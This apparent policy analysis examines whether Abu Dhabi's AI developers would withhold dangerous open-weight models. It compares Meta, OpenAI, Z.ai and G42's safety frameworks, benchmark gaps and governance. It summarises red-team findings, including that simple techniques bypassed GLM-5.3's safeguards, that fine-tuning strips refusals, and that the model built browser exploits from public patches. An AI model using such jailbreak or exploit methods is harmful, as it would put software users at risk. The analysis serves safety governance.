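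In that situation, most of the reasons for openness would still apply. MBZUAI would still gain prestige from having the best fully open model, and it still couldn't charge much for access. The US government might even prefer that people download an Emirati model instead of a Chinese one. Officials could reasonably argue that the release added little risk.

MBZUAI could also release a dangerous model unknowingly. Liu and colleagues left biological and chemical weapons out of their K2 Horizon safety tests. If MBZUAI did the same with a much stronger model, its leaders might never see a result that made them hesitate, and they would publish everything as usual.

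This case depends on what other developers release. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest weights, K2 could become the most capable open model in the world even if it improved no faster than before. Each release would then add real risk, and MBZUAI would also have a model it could sell.

### The case that they would stop

Abu Dhabi would have the strongest reasons to withhold a dangerous model if it were clearly ahead of every open rival. Washington would object to its release, customers would pay for access, and any attack would be easier to blame on the release. Of the motives for openness, only principle and the appeal of being first would still clearly favour publishing the weights, and officials would have to put those ahead of money and their most important foreign relationship.

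Abu Dhabi's developers already accept that some models should stay closed. Al Bannai told TIME in 2024 that the UAE was willing to train future proprietary models for governments and businesses on private data, such as records from hospitals and state-backed industries. "The real jewel is in the private data," he said. He also said he was working on a larger model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o. No Falcon model since then is clearly that competitor, and it is unclear what became of the project.

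The state might also want to keep a dangerous model for itself. Al Bannai was chairman of EDGE, Abu Dhabi's defence technology group, when he announced the first open Falcon model, according to The Express Tribune. Someone in that position would quickly see the military value of a model that could find unknown flaws in an enemy's software. Publishing the model would give the enemy the same tool and help software companies fix those flaws before the UAE could use them.

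MBZUAI could stop giving away its largest models without publicly changing its policy. K2 Horizon came in six sizes, and with a later series MBZUAI could publish the small models and keep the largest on its own servers. Outsiders might not learn that the largest model existed, even if MBZUAI still published more about its work than almost any other developer.

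## How other open developers have handled dangerous capabilities

Meta, for years the best-known advocate of open weights, published its small models and kept the largest to itself for part of 2026. MBZUAI could do the same. OpenAI and the Chinese companies that lead in open models have also had to decide what to do with a model that might help attackers.

### Meta's framework and its Muse models

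Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorts models into three levels of risk. A model is "critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists, and Meta says it will stop developing such a model. A model is "high" if it would help significantly without being enough on its own. Meta says it won't release a "high" model, and will limit access to a core research team until safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate".

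TII and MBZUAI have published no comparable rule. Meta's rule leaves room for interpretation, because a model that only duplicates what attackers can already download doesn't "uniquely" enable anything.

In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open source the path forward for AI. In July 2025, he wrote in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say which capabilities would rule out a release.

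Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first of a new family of models in April 2026, and Meta kept the weights private. In August it published a much smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 license. Muse Glimmer can run on a PC with one consumer graphics chip, according to Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*. Zuckerberg used the launch to call for changes to American policy on open weights, as Scott (2026) reported. Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and declined to say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

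In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of one version of Muse Spark. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta says it can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. The file name of the launch image includes "muse-spark-1-2", so Meta had probably already replaced this version.

Commercial motives alone could explain this pattern. A company loses little revenue by opening an older model once it is selling a better one, and it would do the same with a harmless model. The pattern would suit G42 particularly well because it has shareholders to satisfy. Whatever the developer's motive, the delay would also give outsiders several months to find out what a model can do before its weights became public.

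### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first large language model with published weights since 2019. It had postponed the release twice that summer. The second time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the main tests of gpt-oss. The researchers tried to find out how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make the model, whereas IFM mostly measured refusals in K2 Horizon. They trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and used reinforcement learning to make them as capable as possible. One copy practised biological tasks with a web browser, and another practised the puzzles that hackers solve in security competitions.

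The researchers then compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. The copies did worse than o3. They were slightly better at biology than the open models available at the time, but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI judged the release acceptable partly because of these results.

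OpenAI had therefore checked gpt-oss against both a fixed threshold and other open models, and the results happened to agree. A future K2 model could easily exceed the threshold yet be no more capable than models people can already download. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss doesn't settle what a developer should do in that case.

A test like this is also reliable only for a limited time, because attackers can keep improving a published model with methods the developer didn't have. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* illustrates how large the improvement can be. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from later training. In two hours, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 tasks that require building a working exploit, while GLM-5.3 solved 105. Someone who tested only GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated what its base model could become.

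IFM could run a similar test. It has the chips and its own reinforcement learning software, though it would probably need outside help with the biology. It would be harder to agree beforehand on a result that would stop the release.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai has come closest to facing the choice that Abu Dhabi might face. On 14 August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, tested the model and strengthened the safeguards.

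The model card reports results on three cyber benchmarks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits for real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding vulnerabilities but was well behind at exploiting them. Z.ai describes the model's cyber ability as "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The company would therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of it may have been a surprise.

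Z.ai published the weights later in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

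The delay was useful because it gave the security partners two weeks to look for flaws before everyone else had the same tool. Better safeguards would not have lasted after publication, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, contrasts the temporary delay with the lasting restriction at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their strongest models for security work.

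Z.ai had also helped write the framework that recommends lower warning levels for open developers than for closed ones. It followed the spirit of that advice by pausing, but it still published in the end.

There is less evidence on biology. The GLM-5.3 model card contains no biological tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the previous model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. SaferAI, a non-profit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

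### Moonshot and the Chinese state

Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It kept the promise. Twelve days of API access could reveal serious problems, but Moonshot had set the deadline before the twelve days began, so the interval looks more like part of a product launch than a test the model could fail.

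The release also suggests that developers may keep publishing weights even when their models are valuable. Artificial Analysis scored the new Kimi at 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot was charging as much for it as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a private company gave away the weights of a model this close to the frontier in less than two weeks, a government that cares more about influence than revenue might well do the same.

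Little public evidence suggests that Beijing has limited such releases. Axios presents the GLM-5.3 delay as Z.ai's own decision and mentions no official order. Chinese officials may have given advice privately, but any such advice didn't keep either model closed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models trail closed ones. Raschka took an open model's score on an index built from Artificial Analysis tests and found when a publicly available closed model first did as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

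The gap depends partly on when one measures it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days passed while no better open model appeared. Earlier releases were in the same range. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably larger.

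The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry and Jaeho Lee for the research group Epoch AI, identified GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. It scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that was above GPT-5.4, from March, and just below GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

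Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had previously found a slightly smaller gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
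| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

Public benchmarks may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which is much harder to do with private ones.

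### The marginal-risk argument and its critics

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone warning about open models to specify the threat, assess the risk and defences that already existed without open models, and then show what risk open models added. This was meant to stop people from blaming a model for providing information that anyone could find with a search engine.

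On this view, if Abu Dhabi withheld a model no better than GLM-5.3, legitimate users would lose something and almost nobody would be safer, because attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had applied similar reasoning to closed models. He agreed with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users.

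The argument can't excuse the first developer to release, though. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 should be compared with models whose weights were already public, and it added a lot to what those models could do. American models were better at exploiting flaws, but their developers could monitor users and close accounts.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise the chance by ten points. OpenAI accepted a slight increase in biological ability with gpt-oss, and the next developer could then use gpt-oss as its baseline.

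A model that is no more capable than its rivals may still be easier to misuse. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, too many for most people's computers to run. If a future K2 model had the same skill at a tenth of the size, far more people could run it privately. Each additional model with a dangerous ability also makes that ability harder to withdraw. Websites might agree to remove one dangerous model, but that would achieve little if five others had the same ability.

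Full openness weakens the argument further, because hardly any other developers offer it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the accepted definition of open source requires. A fully open K2 release would therefore include information that most rival developers keep secret, even if the model's weights were unremarkable. That information could be valuable, since all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from a training method rather than a bigger model. Well-funded groups would again benefit most.

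### What happened after GLM-5.3 came out

The first real test of these arguments is still under way. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked as an open model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence of new harm.

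A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He still expected people to muddle through, though he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period.

His original reasoning overlooks the defenders' head start. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the defenders had been working on the problem for months. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had got the weights in April, and it may even show that the delay was useful.

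Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much GLM-5.3 helps an attacker. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users, and GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws. It built working attacks on six recent versions for roughly $1,000 each. Once a user opened a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. Lambert pointed out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, but this has rarely been the hard part of cybercrime.

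Defenders have benefited too. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws. Nobody has yet shown whether attackers or defenders gained more, and the answer could differ for biology, where a defender can't fix a vulnerability with a software update.

### What the gap means for IFM

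K2 is some way behind the best open models, so IFM should get plenty of warning. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. K2 Horizon, launched in September 2026, scored slightly below GLM-5.2 on most of the tests IFM chose. Very roughly, IFM was at least nine months behind the best closed models.

Suppose a closed model crosses a biological threshold in January 2027. If the best open model is four months behind, it would cross in May, and K2 would follow in October or later. IFM could spend those nine months reading other developers' test results and preparing its own tests. From May, it could also watch what people did with an equally capable open model. By October, the marginal-risk argument for releasing K2 would be strong if the May release had gone ahead and had not caused a disaster.

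In cybersecurity, much of that waiting period is already over. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Z.ai published the weights of a comparable model in August. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which suggests that K2 Horizon was at least seven months behind in this area. If IFM keeps pace, a K2 model released in the first half of 2027 could approach the level of Mythos Preview. It might take longer, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for cyber tasks and IFM may not do the same.

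Abu Dhabi may therefore have to decide within a year whether to publish dangerous weights, though its decision would be easier than Z.ai's. IFM's leaders could publish because another developer already had, without ever deciding that dangerous weights should be public.

### Filtering the training data

A developer could try to avoid the choice by ensuring that the model never learns the most dangerous material. The most encouraging evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The models differed mainly in how the team filtered the training text. The team used a word list to find documents that might concern hazardous biology, then a small classifier to select which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

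The filtered models did little better than guessing on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, with no visible loss of other abilities. The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This worked far less well on the filtered models than on models whose developers had added safeguards after training. Open developers need this kind of protection because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, but removing them doesn't supply knowledge the model never learned.

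Such a person can still supply the knowledge in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. A well-funded group could also collect more text than the researchers used. The models they tested were small by current standards, and Casper and colleagues later reported that filtering failed in an experiment on gpt-oss. Nobody has shown that filtering works on a model as large as K2 Horizon's flagship, which can work out some of the removed information from general biology.

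IFM could still add a biological filter at little cost. The filter would have to cover synthetic text as well as web pages and scientific papers, because a model that writes training text can reproduce what was removed from other sources. Filtering would make the model less useful to virologists and vaccine researchers.

Filtering looks much less promising for cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 improved by practising on tasks, and removing documents from the training data doesn't stop a model from learning by trial and error. A developer could leave out hacking exercises, but ordinary debugging teaches many of the same skills. To make K2 safe, IFM would have to make it worse at programming, and IFM advertises K2's programming scores.

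## G42's safety framework and who decides in Abu Dhabi

Of the three developers, only G42 has a written rule that would keep a dangerous model's weights private. The rule came from a promise G42 and TII both made in 2024. MBZUAI made no such promise, though it builds K2, the model most likely to test the rule.

### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to voluntary safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. G42 and TII signed alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

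Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer reduced them. It also promised to assess its models against those thresholds before deploying them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

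On a plain reading, this last promise covers open weights, because publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it. However, the signatories mention weights only in their promise to protect unreleased ones.

The bigger problem is that the commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A model that trails the leaders by nine months, as K2 Horizon did, could cross a fixed threshold without meeting that definition, and its developer could then argue that the commitments did not apply. An Abu Dhabi model is most likely to become dangerous while still behind the leaders, so this gap in coverage matters more there than in San Francisco.

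The signatories also agreed to take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and to share details with those governments that could not be published. This adds some outside scrutiny for most companies, but TII's home government is also its owner.

Nobody can enforce the commitments. A signatory may also change its approach, as long as it explains why in public.

### Two thresholds and how G42 tests for them

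G42 presented its Frontier AI Safety Framework at the Paris summit. SaferAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped write it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the framework's main provisions.

A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new biological weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Since unsecured targets count, a model might cross it without being able to defeat good defences.

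G42 has set no threshold for chemical or nuclear weapons, or for an AI system that escapes human control. It may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and for manipulating people on a large scale.

Testing has two stages. G42 first runs benchmarks, including public ones such as WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. If its model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. Jais 2 would very likely have passed this way, which may be why its developers reported no deeper tests.

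This shortcut saves a lot of work on weak models, but it could miss a dangerous one. G42 mentions overcoming a model's refusals only at the second stage. A model that refused to answer benchmark questions could therefore score low, pass the first stage and be published online, where anyone could train it to stop refusing.

If the benchmarks can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 promises an in-depth evaluation in which testers fine-tune the model, give it software tools and work around its refusals to see what it can do at its best. For hacking, they let it attack examples of secured targets in a safe environment. For biology, they compare its answers about weapons development with those of experts. G42 would also like to watch people carry out safe laboratory experiments with and without the model's help. The published accounts of Jais 2 and K2 Horizon don't include these capability tests.

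G42 does not specify what score would cross a threshold, so two honest evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) criticises this vagueness.

Stelling and colleagues compared twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42's scored 24%, above the median of 18% and below Anthropic's 34%, the highest. They did this work at SaferAI, which had advised G42, so they weren't entirely independent, though they still gave G42 a low score.

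### Four levels of safeguards

G42 has one scale for deployment, which concerns how people use a model, and another for security, which concerns who can get the weights.

| Level | Deployment aim | Security aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No new safeguards against catastrophic misuse | No new safeguards |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Malicious people and groups are highly unlikely to get the weights |
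| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at misuse | Weights and key algorithmic secrets resist concerted theft attempts with state support |
| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted misuse with state support | Weights resist concerted theft attempts with state support |

G42 must have level 2 safeguards in place on both the deployment and security scales before a model crosses either threshold. If it can't meet the deployment level, it must restrict deployment, and if it can't meet the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Once a model crosses a threshold, G42 must also define a more advanced one that requires stronger safeguards, such as level 3. It has not yet chosen the specific measures for level 4.

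### Why level 2 rules out open weights

G42's online summary of the framework lists "potential for open-source release" only under security level 1. Stelling and colleagues quote the full document's entry for level 1, under which no specific measures are required and "G42 may choose to open-source models". The entries they quote for levels 2 and 3 contain neither that permission nor an explicit ban on open-sourcing.

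The ban follows from the aim of level 2, which is to make it highly unlikely that a malicious person could obtain a model's weights. If G42 put a model on Hugging Face, such a person could download it. G42 also could not carry out the measures it lists for level 2, which include role-based permissions, access only from approved locations and separate networks for the systems that hold the weights.

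The level 2 deployment safeguards also require G42 to run the model itself. It filters prompts and answers in real time, reviews stored conversations for anything it missed, and starts with a small group of trusted users. G42 writes that its deployment levels assume nobody has breached the security of its development environment, but publishing the weights would have much the same effect as a breach.

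Level 2 aims to keep malicious people from obtaining the weights, so it would make little sense to protect the weights from theft and then publish them online. G42 describes the security levels as protection against theft, so they could be read more narrowly as not applying when a company publishes its own weights. But that reading does not resolve the deployment problem.

G42's thresholds don't account for what other developers have already released, so a model that was as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 could need level 2 even though anyone can download GLM-5.3. Other companies' rules are more flexible. According to METR, Google DeepMind may accept a model above one of its thresholds if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Amazon asks whether a model helps more than publicly available research and tools.

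G42 has therefore ruled out the best argument a trailing developer would have for publishing. Its executives might well find this restriction pointless when the time came, and they could change the framework. The Frontier AI Governance Board, the internal body that oversees the framework, proposes amendments, and G42's Executive Leadership Committee approves them.

The rule also does little about a model that becomes dangerous after its release. G42 plans to monitor deployed models for signs that they have reached a threshold, but it can't monitor private copies. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 0% for how its assessments account for improvements made after a model's initial training. Further training made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, and someone could train a G42 model released at level 1 in the same way.

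### A K2 successor that crosses the cyber threshold

Suppose that in 2027 IFM finishes a successor to K2 Horizon that can break into a company's network and disable its systems without human help. Assume for now that everyone involved treats it as a G42 model.

The first-stage benchmarks would not clear K2. G42 can skip the in-depth evaluation only by comparing a model with one that is definitely below the threshold. If GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold too, showing that K2 was weaker than GLM-5.3 would not be enough, and G42 would have to do the in-depth evaluation.

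Inception could run some of the tests, since it has already built safety evaluations for G42. IFM's researchers know the model best, but many of them want to publish it. G42 consults outside experts only when it considers this appropriate, so the testers could all come from organisations with a stake in the release.

The results would go to the Frontier AI Governance Board and the Executive Leadership Committee, which are supposed to receive a detailed report on G42's most advanced models at least every six months. IFM released K2 Think V2 less than eight weeks after K2-V2, so these reports alone would be too slow. G42 also promises to evaluate models before deployment, which should cover any released between reports.

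The board has four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Andrew Jackson, then the chief responsible AI officer, led the board at the launch, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). All four members work for G42, so none is independent of the company, though the general counsel has professional reasons to worry about liability.

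If the board found that the model had crossed the threshold, IFM would have to keep the weights private and secure every copy, including any backups in Amazon's cloud. The same would apply to checkpoints from late in training, which would be almost as capable as the finished model. G42 and IFM could then offer the model through a monitored API, starting with trusted users. They would not have to stop developing it unless they failed to secure the weights. They could still publish smaller models from the same series that tested below the threshold.

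The framework is less clear about the training recipe. Level 2 protects the weights and "sensitive data", while "key algorithmic secrets" appear only at level 3. IFM could perhaps publish its training code and data pipelines without breaking the level 2 rules. A government with enough chips could then make its own version of the model, even though G42 had followed its framework.

An executive who wanted to publish the weights might not need to amend the framework. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a procedure that lets a business leader ask in advance for an exception to the company's Responsible AI Policy, and the framework is one of the 23 initiatives that put this policy into practice. G42 doesn't say whether an exception could cover a model above a frontier threshold.

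### Whether K2 is a G42 model

All of this assumes that the framework covers K2, which is doubtful. The framework refers to "G42's models" and "our models", but researchers at MBZUAI, a separate institution, train K2. G42 helped to launch K2 Think and K2 Think V2, but it could have done so without taking responsibility for the models.

Jais is a much easier case, because G42's subsidiary Inception controls its distribution. G42 also keeps an internal repository of every model it is developing, from the design phase on. If K2 is in that repository, G42 presumably regards it as partly its own.

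G42 also vets AI systems from outside the company. Since 2025 it has asked vendors more than forty questions about matters such as training data, privacy and legal compliance. If MBZUAI gave unsatisfactory answers about a dangerous K2 model, G42 could refuse to use the model in its products, but MBZUAI could still publish it.

G42 has some informal influence through its chief executive, Peng Xiao, who is one of MBZUAI's trustees and could raise a worrying test result with the others. The trustees would then decide on behalf of a university that has never adopted G42's thresholds.

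The unclear boundary could also allow G42 to leave MBZUAI to publish a model that G42's own framework forbids it from releasing openly. Nothing suggests that anyone is planning this, but G42 could remove the doubt by stating clearly which joint models it considers its own.

### What G42 has done since

G42 planned to spend the first six months setting up governance and basic security, and the next six on safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. On that schedule, the framework should have been fully working by about February 2026.

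One part appeared at the start, when, according to Aletihad, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that uses Inception's safety evaluations to measure the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. G42 therefore had tools for testing chemical risks before it had a chemical threshold. IFM, which left chemical and biological uplift out of its K2 Horizon tests, could have asked G42, a familiar partner, for help.

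The transparency report followed in October 2025. G42 describes four bodies with a say over AI projects ("RAI" stands for responsible AI):

| Body | Role |
| --- | --- |
| RAI Executive Council | Sets priorities, approves policies and reports to G42's board of directors |
| Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee | Evaluates and approves frontier and other high-risk uses before deployment |
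| RAI Review Committee | Reviews products for all G42 companies and can halt a project in extreme cases |
| RAI Team | Does the daily work and signs off on projects |

The second of these seems to be the framework's governance board under a new name. Having several bodies that can object is good for safety, but G42 doesn't explain what happens if the Review Committee wants to halt a project that the frontier committee has approved. The Executive Council gets its authority from the chief executive, so Xiao would presumably settle the dispute. When the report came out, the council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet done much.

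The link to the board of directors is an improvement, since Stelling and colleagues had given the framework 0% for board-level oversight. Through the council, a dispute over a dangerous model could now reach Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs the board, and the American investors who sit on it.

G42 has been slower with outside checks. Its framework includes an annual external review, and Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for its plans to involve external auditors, the highest score among the twelve developers. The score covers written commitments, which a developer may not carry out. In October 2025, eight months after publishing the framework, G42 still wrote that it "will conduct annual external governance audits". The first review was due in February 2026.

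The report also introduces "flow-down requirements", conditions that G42 places on customers who take its models. G42 may limit how they use a model or require them to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Two months later, the partners released Jais 2 under Apache 2.0, which contains no such conditions.

G42 has become more supportive of open models in public. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia that promotes open models for cyber defence. According to The National (2026), Xiao called frontier open models "an essential part" of the future of AI, alongside closed ones, and said developers should build in security from the start.

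That position appears to conflict with G42's framework. An open model that could defend a network against the best attackers would probably also be good at attacking one. If it crossed the framework's cyber threshold, G42 could not publish it. Xiao may have meant that G42 would support and use other companies' open models, which the framework does not forbid.

### TII and MBZUAI have no framework

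In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed TII among the organisations that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework. TII was by then ten months past the deadline for publishing one. Mistral and Zhipu were on the same list.

TII could fairly reply that its recent models are too weak to need a safety framework, but Naver and Cohere published theirs even though their models also trail the leaders. Without a published framework, TII's main promise, not to deploy a model whose risks exceed its thresholds, is also hard to apply because TII has not said what those thresholds are.

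MBZUAI is not one of the twenty organisations that had signed by then. Research institutions could sign, as TII did. MBZUAI therefore has no public commitment to test for dangerous abilities or to withhold a model that has them. Its leaders may have private rules, and the researchers who wrote frankly about K2 Horizon's weak safety training would presumably speak up about something much worse.

MBZUAI could fix this quickly by adopting G42's thresholds for K2. It already works with G42 and Microsoft on the Responsible AI Future Foundation, a research institute the three set up in Abu Dhabi. But MBZUAI would then be promising to give up full openness above level 1, and that openness sets K2 apart from its rivals.

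### Who could stop a release

The officials who could stop a release are easier to identify than the rules they would follow. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, could hold back a Falcon model, and so could Faisal Al Bannai or Sheikh Khaled at the government council above her. At MBZUAI, the decision would normally start with Eric Xing, the president. Khaldoon Al Mubarak and the other trustees could overrule him, and the state could replace the trustees, as it did in February 2025. At G42, Xiao answers to a board under Sheikh Tahnoon.

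Most of these people also sit on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which would be the natural place to adopt one rule for Falcon, Jais and K2. It would also be a convenient place to settle a single urgent case, because its members already run or supervise the developers of all three models.

Sheikh Tahnoon probably has the most influence over whether a model is released, because he chairs both the AI council and G42 and appointed MBZUAI's trustees. As national security adviser, he would presumably also hear from the security services about any model with military uses. Only his brother, the president, clearly outranks him on such a question. This is an inference from the offices he holds, but IFM seems very unlikely to publish a model over his objection. American officials who wanted to stop a release would have good reason to approach him first.

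G42 also writes that the federal government oversees responsible AI through the "UAE Ministry of AI", the portfolio of Omar Al Olama. The company doesn't describe what the ministry does to check a model before release.

On domestic law, G42 refers to the UAE's AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines, which cover fairness, accountability, transparency and safety. It also mentions "regulations", but doesn't name one that governs the release of model weights. These principles could support withholding a model on safety grounds, though transparency might favour publishing it. A general law on cybercrime or weapons technology might also apply to a dangerous release.

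The law matters less here than it would for a private company. A government that wants to stop an independent developer needs a law, or at least a credible threat of one, but Abu Dhabi's leaders can instruct an institute they own and a university whose trustees they appoint. That control also makes it unlikely that anyone would enforce a law against a release those leaders had approved.

Their authority helps only if they hear about the danger in time. G42's framework requires staff to report test results to senior executives. MBZUAI has published no equivalent, so the AI council might learn what the next model could do from someone who had downloaded it.

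## American leverage through chips and the Microsoft agreement

The American government has more influence over Falcon, Jais and K2 than any other government except Abu Dhabi's. TII, G42 and MBZUAI train their models on American chips, and the UAE wants to buy many more. American officials have used this dependence to get Chinese equipment out of G42 and to learn more about who uses its data centres. None of the published terms restricts the release of model weights, and the only term about training models concerns work for Chinese customers.

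### Microsoft's stake in G42

In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Brad Smith would join G42's board as part of the deal (Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Microsoft, 2024).

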